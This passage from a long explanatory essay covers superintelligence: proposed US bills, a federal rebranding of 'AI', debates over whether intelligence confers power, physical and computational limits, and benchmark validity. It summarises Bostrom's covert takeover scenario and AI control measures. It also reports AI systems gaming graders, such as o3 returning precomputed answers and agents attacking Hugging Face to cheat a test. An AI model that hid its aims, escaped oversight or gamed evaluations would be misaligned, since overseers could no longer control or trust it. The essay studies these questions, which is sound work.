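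A supporter could answer that this is the purpose of a precursor clause, just as governments control the material for nuclear bombs as well as the bombs. Sanders and Casar compare their penalties, up to 20 years in prison, to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The dangers are comparable, but a company can know whether it has plutonium, and inspectors can weigh it. It is much harder to know whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, even for METR after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so an engineer would need to know in advance what counts as a violation.

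The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new federal department had written rules. Stan reports that the threshold for "advanced" is 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. If efficiency triples every year, the lower threshold keeps the rule current for about two more years.

Neither bill is law, and both will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the next Congress. The current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it. A new bill would have to specify whether it forbids AI that helps with AI research, AI that does most of the research, or only research that AI is making faster and faster.

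### Clauses an evaluator could test

The table covers the main clauses in the two bills and the Statement.

| Clause | Where it appears | Could an evaluator test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training took more than 10^26 or 10^25 operations | S. 2938; Sanders–Casar | Yes, from the developer's records |
| Works autonomously for long stretches | S. 2938 | Yes, after someone sets a length and a success rate |
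| Matches or exceeds people in most domains or tasks | S. 2938; in similar words, Sanders–Casar | Only with a list of tasks and a human baseline |
| Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Statement | Only with a list of tasks, a margin and a limit on exceptions |
| Could modify itself and escape oversight | S. 2938 | Tests can find this ability but cannot rule it out |
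| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Sanders–Casar | Partly, but "greatly" needs a number |
| Can plan and execute humanity's disempowerment | Sanders–Casar | Only in parts |
| Poses unprecedented risks to humanity | S. 2938 | No, this is a judgement about the results |

The only clause that can be applied now is based on a count of computing operations, which does not measure intelligence. Most of the others need a number or a list of tasks, which Congress could let an expert agency set, as it does with limits on pollutants. The clauses on escaping oversight and on disempowerment have a more serious problem, because they concern what a system might do in circumstances that nobody can safely create.

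### A new name for AI

While legislators were trying to narrow the meaning of "superintelligence", President Donald Trump widened it to cover all AI. On 22 September 2026, he told the United Nations General Assembly that he would use the word instead of "AI" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", Roll Call reported. Walker (2026) reported the same day, in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, that the change would apply to official documents.

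A week later, Trump made it official with an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). According to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), the order makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal government's preferred term for AI in documents and communications.

In this usage, every AI system is superintelligent. A federal law of 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition covers a program that suggests films, so officials would now call such a program a super intelligence in a government memo. An executive order cannot change the definitions in a statute, and each of the two bills defines superintelligence for its own purposes. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill, agencies could therefore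 still use "SI" for software that the ban did not cover.

Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Eight days later, the word was still causing confusion and some agencies were still writing "AI", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Trump had just called the new name "a much more accurate term".

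Zuckerberg and Elon Musk made the same switch from "AI" to "superintelligence" on their companies' third-quarter earnings calls, according to a CNBC report that the journalist Amanda Caswell discusses in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Caswell objects that calling something "super" does not make it so. The ambiguity is useful to a company because investors may take the word in Bostrom's sense and imagine a machine that outthinks everyone, when the company has promised only a better assistant.

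A reader can often tell the two uses apart by replacing "superintelligence" with "AI". Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and the meaning hardly changes with "AI", which he had said himself a moment earlier. The same change makes Wang's announcement that superintelligence is arriving absurd, because AI arrived long ago. He must therefore mean something that existing AI might not be, and one can ask him to define it.

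## Whether a superintelligence would be all-powerful

Trump's claim that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" is true only if great intelligence brings great power. Many people who fear superintelligence think it does, and some of them expect a machine that nobody could resist. Philosophers of religion have long argued about what unlimited power would be, and their distinctions help specify what such a machine would have to be able to do.

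### What "all-powerful" could mean

In its most extreme sense, omnipotence is the power to bring about anything, even a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence*, Descartes seems to have understood it this way, while Aquinas and Maimonides thought the idea incoherent. If someone could make a cube with no shape, such a cube would be possible, but it is impossible because a cube has a shape by definition.

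A weaker sense limits omnipotence to what is logically possible. This seems to lead to the paradox of the stone. Can an omnipotent agent make a stone so heavy that she cannot move it? If she can, there is a stone she cannot move, and if she can't, there is a stone she cannot make. The answer depends on whether she could ever lose her omnipotence. If she couldn't, a stone too heavy for her is as impossible as the shapeless cube, and her inability to make it doesn't count against her omnipotence. If she could, she can make the stone and move it while she is omnipotent, then give up her powers and be unable to move it.

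A machine falls short of this standard simply because it has to work within the laws of physics. Those laws rule out a spaceship that outruns light, for example, even though the idea involves no contradiction. A machine could also lose its power, which would depend on chips and electricity. And it could certainly build a safe that it was unable to open.

On a third account, an omnipotent being has as much overall power as any being could have. This definition does not fit a machine either, because a second machine running the same program with one more data centre might be more powerful.

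People fear a machine so much more powerful than they are that it could achieve its aims against any opposition they could offer. The Sanders–Casar bill's clause on disempowering humanity relies on a similar idea. A definition of this kind of power has to cover a wide range of aims, including some that people would fight to prevent. Otherwise a thermostat would qualify, because nobody objects to its keeping a room at 20 °C. The definition also has to specify the opposition, because eight billion people acting together, with AI systems of their own, could resist far more effectively than one government taken by surprise.

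Philosophers also distinguish power from ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes power as ability plus opportunity, so an agent is not omnipotent if circumstances keep her from using her abilities. Similarly, an AI system's capability is what it can do when given the means, while its power is what it can bring about in the world as it is. A superintelligence locked in a vault would be highly capable but might have no power.

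Two omnipotent agents probably could not coexist, because if one tried to move a feather while the other tried to keep it still, at least one would fail. Two superintelligences could both be all-powerful relative to people. But if one of them worked for people, the other would have to overcome both the people and the superintelligence helping them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the comparison into a formula:

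G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. Nobody has a unit that measures both, so the formula is only a sketch, but it separates the claim that AI is advancing faster than control from the claim that AI has overtaken it. Suppose AI capability rises from 10 to 30 while control rises from 50 to 60. AI has advanced faster, but C_AI − C_control has only moved from −40 to −30, so people are still in control.

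Control is also a matter of degree. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and that they can lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one. When its agent attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI lost control of the test but not of the agent, which it could still shut down. People would be unable to stop an all-powerful machine at any level.

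### The case that intelligence brings power

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that a system could have, each of which means being far better than people at a particular task. The last column of the table adds to his list what each superpower would still need from outside the system.

| Superpower | What it could bring | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
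| Intelligence amplification | A still more intelligent system | Chips, and time on them |
| Strategizing | Plans that overcome intelligent opponents | Information, and some way to act |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers, including the system's own guards | People who listen |
| Hacking | Stolen money and computers, control of machinery | A network connection |
| Technology research | New weapons and means of surveillance | Laboratories and factories |
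| Economic productivity | Wealth, which buys most other things | Customers |

A system with one superpower could use it to acquire others. For example, it could gain access to chips by hacking and use them to improve itself. Bostrom describes a takeover in four phases. At first the system needs human programmers to improve it. Then it becomes better than they are at designing AI and improves itself. Next it prepares in secret, hiding its aims and perhaps persuading people to build things for it. It acts openly only when nobody can stop it.

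By then it would have a **decisive strategic advantage**, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The size of a lead depends on the pace of progress as well as the time between rivals. Suppose one project is six months ahead. If capabilities double every three months, its system is four times as capable as its rival's. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. This is why Bostrom thinks a single winner is much more likely after a fast takeoff than a slow one.

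The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom argues that an AI might lack the reasons human governments have for holding back. Leaders fear losses, doubt their plans will work, and need the support of officials and soldiers who may refuse to take part.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI could use its intelligence to develop powerful technology, as humans did. Humans started without factories or weapons, worked out how to make simple tools, used those to make better ones, and eventually built nuclear bombs. An AI with an internet connection would start from a much better position, they say, because it could earn or steal money and pay people to do physical work. They don't claim to know which technologies it would invent, but they expect it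 to beat humanity, just as a weak chess player expects to lose to Kasparov without knowing which moves he will make.

In an earlier essay, Yudkowsky compared our position to that of medieval people given the plans for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not foresee that cold air would come out, because they don't know the relation between pressure and temperature that the design relies on. So people's failure to think of a way for a machine to defeat them is weak evidence that no way exists, though it is no evidence that one does. An argument that fills every gap with unknown physics could never be disproved.

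*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that others in this school expect people could never regain control of an escaped superintelligence or change its goals. One writer it quotes thinks an AI would know exactly what to say to make people do what it wants, so merely letting it send emails "gives it vast power over the world". Emails would give it that power only if readers acted on them, so the claim depends heavily on how far people can be persuaded.

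An AI could hack computers without anyone's agreement, and there is better evidence that AI can do this. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Each flaw could let someone who already had limited access to a computer gain more. The AI also drafted patches, and whether the skill helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how fast people install them.

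### The case that capability is not power

The main opposing view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that power, "the ability to modify one's environment", matters more than intelligence. People today have nearly the same brains as their ancestors before farming, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they compare AI alone with people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent.

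Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from the same history, but each side leaves something out. Brains matter, since chimpanzees have been around for as long as people and have no nuclear weapons, but so do accumulated knowledge and equipment, since Stone Age people had the brains and no nuclear weapons either. The remaining dispute is over how long a machine that could start from everything people already know would take to turn a better mind into better equipment.

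Narayanan and Kapoor write that greater capability may lead to greater power, and greater power may lead to a loss of human control. People who expect superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on aligning powerful systems with human goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but think people can prevent greater capability from leading to greater power.

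Many of their methods come from ordinary engineering. Under the rule of "least privilege", a program gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker automatically halts a system when a measurement passes a safe limit. Auditors check the system's work without approving every action in advance. A system would also have to work reliably in minor roles before anyone gave it an important one. If a company sent a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and the robot stole them, the company would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory.

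This works well against a system that blunders, but less well against one that behaves impeccably until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine a system's internals, which they could never do with a human conspirator. Examining the internals helps only if defenders can interpret what they find.

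The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats an AI's capabilities and the environment in which people deploy it as separate factors in whether it could escape control. The capabilities it lists include deceiving people and making copies of itself.

A superintelligence's power would depend on its environment as well as its skill. The best chess program in the world loses to a club player if it starts with only its king. Superior skill wins only when the initial disadvantage is small enough. People now own nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations, so a superintelligence would start with very few resources, and nobody knows how much it would need to prevail over people.

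### Replies from both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that hospitals and courts still mostly rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project (the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario), objects that caution among typical users will not protect anyone, because the most aggressive users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to approve it.

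Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, citing an American Medical Association survey. Only about 12 percent of doctors in the survey had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Both figures are now old, and neither matters much for the question of power, because a machine trying to take over would need only a few people with access to something important.

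The AI Futures Project names AI companies, governments and armed forces as the groups whose use of AI matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs a study of its own. This is a serious gap in an argument about power, because armed forces might deliberately connect AI to weapons, and safeguards against a system acquiring weapons don't help if people give it access to them.

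The two sides also disagree about whether "more intelligent than people" means anything. The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from a 2017 paper that applied the standard objections to superintelligence to size, and concluded that no machine can be larger than a human. The paper argued that size has no single scale, since a snake can be longer than a person but thinner, and that a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. A jumbo jet is larger than a person despite these arguments. The joke answers the objection that intelligence is vague, but not the objection about power, because even a jumbo jet needs a pilot and fuel to fly.

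Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could help settle the matter. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance causes most of the remaining error in these tasks and skilled people are already close to the limit. They dismiss existing tests of persuasion because the participants had little to lose, for example a £20 bonus that would go to charity.

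The AI Futures Project replies that evolution never selected people for accuracy in forecasting contests, so it would be surprising if they had reached the limit of accuracy. AI as Normal Technology responds that human ability includes human tools. A team of forecasters can keep improving with better data and software, and the limit moves when, for example, opinion polls get better. Counting tools as part of human ability makes the prediction harder to test, because if most of a team's accuracy comes from its AI, the people add something only when they improve on the AI's answer.

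The near-tie between professional forecasters and AI systems in the summer of 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far. It also fits the view that AI is overtaking people, because the gap was much larger a year earlier. A few more years of contests should show whether AI levels off or pulls ahead.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, people might not be much safer. A machine that cannot persuade a technician to betray her employer may still be able to offer her a well-paid contract to grow a harmless-looking culture of bacteria. As far as she can tell, accepting is in her own interest.

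The deepest disagreement between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor is about self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects it to produce systems capable enough to remove other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They give the example of American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are well known. Cleverer proposals for reform would not have helped much, because the obstacle is getting many organisations to agree.

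This is a good reason to expect slow change in systems that need wide agreement, but a weaker reason to feel safe from an adversary, who can look for a way to act without anyone's agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Limits of physics and mathematics

Some limits would apply to any machine, no matter how people treated it. Genewein and colleagues call superintelligence "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and sort its limits into six kinds: fundamental physics, real time, physical manipulation, ignorance, complexity theory and logic.

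Physics limits how much computing a machine can do with a given amount of energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules for each bit erased. A modern AI chip uses roughly 5 × 10^(−13) joules for one arithmetic operation. Even if each operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses about 170,000 times the minimum.

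Physics also limits how fast a computer can run. In 2000 Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, calculated that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use all its mass as energy for computing, its limit would be about 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Such a computer would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, so nobody expects to build one. But a machine with a billionth of a billionth of that speed would still be about five million times as fast as all human brains together, using Kurzweil's estimate that they perform 10^26 calculations per second.

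Mathematics sets limits that no amount of energy can remove. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop, which is why nobody can build AIXI. This limit appears even in tiny programs. A simple idealised computer with two symbols and five internal states, started on a blank tape, either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. With six states, the maximum number of steps before stopping has more digits than the observable universe has atoms, and no general method can calculate this maximum for every number of states.

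Other problems are solvable but may take too long. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed answer that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have answers that are easy to check but no fast general method for finding them. If the best method takes 2^n steps for a problem with n parts, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time, and one a billion times faster only about thirty more.

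Even that may be too pessimistic. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the hardest of these problems need a number of steps that grows exponentially, but Genewein and colleagues mention candidate disproofs that AI produced in 2026. If the hypothesis is false, the time needed could grow more slowly and still be impractical.

These limits also concern the worst cases, and real problems are often much easier. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. A delivery company can usually make do with a route one percent longer than the best. A machine that found such routes would beat a competitor whose routes were five percent longer than the best, even though neither could solve the problem in general.

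### Limits of information and time

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors of measurement grow until they swamp the forecast. If the error doubles every T days, then after t days it is

initial error × 2^(t/T)

A thousandfold better measurement therefore extends a forecast by only about ten doubling times, because 2^10 is 1,024. If errors in the weather doubled every two days, forecasts would reach 20 days further. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds double much faster. No amount of intelligence helps here without better data. Even AIXI, the theoretical limit on learning, can only make the best use of what it observes.

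But a machine can often achieve its goal without a forecast. A farmer who cannot predict rain a month ahead can build a reservoir, and someone who cannot predict an election a year ahead may be able to influence it, or may have plans that work whoever wins. Long, rigid plans fail when events are unpredictable, so an agent that can notice changes and respond quickly has an advantage, and a machine might be very good at that.

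Waiting limits projects in a similar way. If a share w of a project's time goes on waiting and thinking becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

If a project spends a tenth of its time on experiments, faster thinking can never make it more than ten times faster, just as waiting for chips limits AI research. Thinking ten times faster speeds the project up 5.3 times, and thinking a hundred times faster speeds it up 9.2 times.

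Medicine can be much less favourable than this. Scientists designed Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and Americans began receiving it in December. An infinitely intelligent designer would have saved only two days of those eleven months. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Developers saved most of that time by running stages in parallel and building factories before they had trial results, while regulators reviewed data as it came in. Much of the wait for earlier vaccines therefore came from how people organised the work, and only some of it from biology. A superintelligence might reduce both parts by suggesting better arrangements and replacing some experiments with simulations, but a side effect that takes two years to appear in patients would still take two years.

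Building things takes time as well. Suppose a machine controls a thousandth of the world's industry. If it can double its share every year, it needs about ten years to match everyone else, and people have a long time to notice. If it can double its share every month, it needs about ten months. Bacteria show that physics allows much faster copying. One bacterium that divides every twenty minutes would become a tonne of bacteria in about 20 hours if it had enough food, which it never does. How fast a machine could expand therefore depends largely on whether it could design something that spreads like bacteria and does useful work, or would have to rely on mines, ships and construction crews.

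### Which limits lie near human level

A limit on a machine's abilities protects people only if it leaves the machine unable to overcome their resistance. For example, chess programs can't calculate every possible game, but they can still beat human players, who can't either.

| Limit | How close people are to it | Effect in a contest with people |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and speed of computing | Extremely far below it | Almost none |
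| Undecidable and very hard problems | They face the same limit | Little, except where people rely on such problems for protection, as in encryption |
| Chaos and chance | Close in weather forecasting, perhaps in politics | Spoils long-range plans, but not quick responses |
| Waiting for experiments | Close in fields such as medicine | Delays new technology |
| Building things | Close with present industry, far if machines can copy themselves like bacteria | Delays physical power by days or by decades |
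| Access and permission | People set it themselves | Can prevent a takeover while it holds |

The most precise limits are therefore the least reassuring. Lloyd's limit on computation gives an exact figure, but it allows machines far more powerful than they would need to be to outthink people. The time a machine would need to build an industrial base is a much more important limit, and nobody can calculate it.

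Similarly, Genewein and colleagues argue that we cannot tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate and wildlife. As far as anyone knows, none of these contradicts a law of physics, but each might require more data, experiments or construction than a superintelligence could manage in a useful time.

People can remove the last limit in the table themselves, even if no AI attacks them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines people's safeguards, from passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer do without it. A system far below superintelligence could gain power in the second way. It would not need to defeat anyone, because companies and ministries would give it more authority for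 sensible reasons.

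## Why it is hard to set a measurable objective

Developers who want to build a superintelligence have to decide what it should do and how to tell whether it has done it. People use the word "objective" for both, and also for a number used in training. An **announced goal** is what the developer says the system is for. A **test** is a procedure meant to show whether the system has met that goal. A **training objective** is the number that training adjusts the system to make as large as possible.

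Suppose a company announces a system "to cure disease" and starts with one kind of cancer. In training, the system designs molecules, and a program scores each one by predicting how tightly it will stick to a protein the tumour needs. The test is a clinical trial, which a drug passes if tumours shrink within six months.

The system could do well on only the training objective. If the scoring program overrates greasy molecules, the system will design very greasy ones and get record scores, but these drugs may do nothing for patients in the trial or afterwards. The system could also pass only the test. If its scores stay low and the company still runs trials of 20 useless drugs, each with a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes.

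The system could also meet only the announced goal. Suppose it finds in old medical records that patients who took a common antibiotic recovered. The antibiotic hardly sticks to the protein, so it scores low, and it works too slowly to shrink tumours in six months. Doctors prescribe it anyway, and five years later their patients are well.

A five-year trial would measure the goal more closely. But training may need millions of scores, and nobody can wait five years for each, so the training objective has to be quick and easy to measure. The goal for superintelligence is usually some version of outperforming people at virtually everything, and it is hard to find a test for that, even a slow and laborious one.

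### No list contains every task

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a useful definition of AI's ultimate goal must be feasible, consistent and assessable. They think OpenAI's definition of AGI is not assessable, because examiners would have to compare AI with people on a set of tasks that keeps growing. A definition that covers virtually all tasks has the same problem.

The main difficulty in testing a system on "all tasks" is that nobody has a pool of them to sample from. The number of tasks is a smaller problem, because examiners can test a random sample. If a system would fail more than 1 percent of the tasks in a pool, it has less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 tasks drawn at random, whether the pool contains ten thousand tasks or ten billion.

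Even benchmarks for narrower abilities rarely use random samples of tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 17 percent used any random sampling, while 39 percent relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. Such data can distort the results. If a benchmark takes its questions from an exam that bans calculators, the questions will use easy numbers, and the score won't predict how well a model handles harder ones. Someone also has to decide how much each task counts, just as the choice of programming language sets the weights in the Legg-Hutter score.

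One response is to cover less. *A Definition of AGI* specifies a large collection of tasks that anyone can assess by hand, but its target is the level of a well-educated person, and it deliberately leaves out superhuman ability. *ASI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark named after artificial superintelligence, tests whether AI can carry out scientific research projects with less and less guidance about method. A perfect score would not show whether the system could run a school or negotiate a treaty. Genewein and colleagues describe designing a finite, practical benchmark for general superhuman intelligence as an unsolved problem.

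### Goodhart's law

A score can become misleading because people use it to choose or train systems. Goodhart's law describes this problem and is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a related remark about monetary policy in 1975.

The mildest version of the law is a matter of luck. Suppose a system's score is its true ability plus a random error unrelated to that ability, and both follow bell curves. A system with an unusually high score has then probably been lucky as well as able. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for this. If the errors average zero, it is

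expected true ability = average + (score − average) × A / (A + E)

where A is the variance of true ability among the systems and E is the variance of the error. If A and E are equal, the fraction is one half, so a system that scores 30 points above average will typically be only 15 points better than average. The table shows what to expect from a system that scores 80 when the average is 50.

| Spread of the error | Share of the measured lead that is real | Expected true ability |
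|---|---|---|
| Half the spread of ability | 80% | 74 |
| Equal to the spread of ability | 50% | 65 |
| Twice the spread of ability | 20% | 56 |

Averaging four tests with independent errors halves the spread of the error, which is enough to move from the second row to the first. Choosing the best of many attempts increases the effect of luck on the score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good, luck alone would typically make the best score about two standard deviations of error too high.

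With errors of this kind, choosing the system with the highest score still makes sense, because expected ability always rises with the score. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, language models learned to get high scores from a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. A separate "gold" model stood in for the people. But as the reward model's scores rose, the gold scores rose at first and then fell, which cannot happen under the formula.

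The paper's main explanation is that training pushed the models towards answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

The outcome also depends on how common very large errors are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if ability and error both follow bell curves, and ability varies more than error, selecting for ever higher scores still selects for ever greater ability. The paper also analyses a case in which error follows a power law, so that enormous errors are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. An extreme score is then almost certainly the result of an extreme error. In this example, the largest errors tend to occur where ability is lowest, so selecting for the highest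 scores drives ability towards its minimum.

Suppose 1,000 AI systems would score between 40 and 60 on their actual performance, but the weakest finds a bug in the scoring program that gives it 100. Anyone who picks the system with the top score gets the weakest one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that in such cases it may be critical to stop maximising the measure. But to know when to stop, developers need another way to track progress towards the true goal.

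AI systems do find such bugs. In June 2025 METR reported that o3, an OpenAI model, had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task it was supposed to make a program run faster, but instead it found and returned the answer that the grading software had already calculated. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also trying to cheat on a test. Genewein and colleagues doubt that such incidents are isolated. Automated graders check for behaviour their designers anticipated, but agents with enough computing power can search for behaviour outside those checks.

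Scores can also be too high because the test questions were in the training data, a problem known as contamination. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in public software projects. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang and colleagues gave models the description of each fault, but not the project's files, and asked which file contained the fault. The models named the correct file up to 76 percent of the time for faults in the benchmark, but at most 53 percent of the time for projects outside it. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since a description can hint at a file's name, but the difference suggests that the models also remembered the projects.

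### Construct validity

Even without luck or cheating, a score may measure the wrong thing. **Construct validity** is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. It matters most for things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces the concept to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity, and each is hard to get for superintelligence.

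| Evidence | What examiners would have to show | Why this is hard for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks cover all of intelligence, not only the parts that are easy to score | Nobody has a full list of tasks |
| Predictive | Systems with higher scores do better at real work later | Work at this level may take years to judge |
| Convergent | The scores agree with other tests of intelligence | The other tests may share the same fault |
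| Discriminant | The scores do not simply track something else, such as memory | Many abilities improve together as models grow |

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) explains the problem with convergent evidence using an imaginary test called IntelliBench. Its designers might cite agreement with older intelligence benchmarks as support, but that agreement is evidence against IntelliBench if the older benchmarks measure something other than intelligence. The paper's alternative explanation for the agreement is that using more computing power in training raises scores on many tests at once.

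A set of tests can be useful even when their results correlate only weakly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 benchmarks, gives the example of the Apgar score for newborns. It adds up signs such as heart rate and muscle tone, which need not rise and fall together for the total to be useful. Intelligence might be a similar composite, so examiners need a theory of what intelligence is before they can interpret correlations between tests.

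Experiments can show that a benchmark does not measure what it is meant to. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested AI agents on biology questions that were supposed to require analysing data. The agents answered most of them correctly before opening any files. The researchers also withdrew the data, or changed it so that it pointed to the opposite conclusion. A scientist who relied on the data would then change their conclusion, but neither the benchmark's score nor the AI judges revealed whether the agents did so. Many people would still find the agents useful, but the score was not evidence that the agents could learn from new data.

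Few benchmarks come with thorough checks of this kind. Bean and colleagues found that 53 percent of the 445 benchmarks came with some evidence of construct validity, and only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Almost half of the benchmark designers' definitions were contested. A benchmark can be good even if nobody has published evidence of its validity, so *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) is too harsh in concluding that the lack of validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". But anyone declaring that superintelligence had arrived would need that evidence.

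### Judging work beyond the judge's ability

Examiners can mark an answer that is easier to check than to find, even if the system that produced it is more capable than any of them. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1, a 21-digit number, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check them with one multiplication.

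Games are easy to judge because the rules determine who won. Forecasts are also easy to judge once the date arrives, even if nobody understands how the forecaster reached them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists other work with easy, exact checks, such as computer code that a machine can run and puzzles with fixed rules. But for open-ended writing, developers usually have to rely on people's preferences or on models that imitate those preferences.

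Measurable objectives are harder to set for strategy and policy. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites a 2009 finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that experts' intuition is reliable when their field has regularities to learn and they have had long practice with feedback. Chess players have both, but a minister may reform a pension system only once, and the results may arrive after she has left office. In ethics there may be no feedback at all, because no event can settle whether a moral view was right.

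*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes testing systems through small claims that people can check. Suppose a system writes a 500-page proof that nobody can follow as a whole. A rival system objects that page 212 treats 91 as prime, and a person can confirm that 91 is 7 × 13. The method works only if mistakes can be traced to small claims like this one. The paper warns against using it elsewhere, and notes that a system might learn to make errors that the checkers miss.

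### Contests and machine-checked proofs

Head-to-head contests don't need a judge who understands the play. They also get harder as the competitors improve, so there is no maximum score. Genewein and colleagues list such contests among the ways to create tests automatically. A contest can show that one system beats another at a particular game.

Contests between systems do not always give a ranking. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to win more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. Their program exploited a weakness in KataGo but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, no order of strength fits all three results. Much important work also has no winner. If two systems competed to persuade voters about pensions, the result would show which was more persuasive,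 but the winner might not have the better policy.

Proof checkers give more certainty. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so people can trust the result even if the proof is too long or strange for them to understand. This is one reason mathematicians could accept AI-written proofs of famous conjectures in 2026. People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually much easier than checking the proof.

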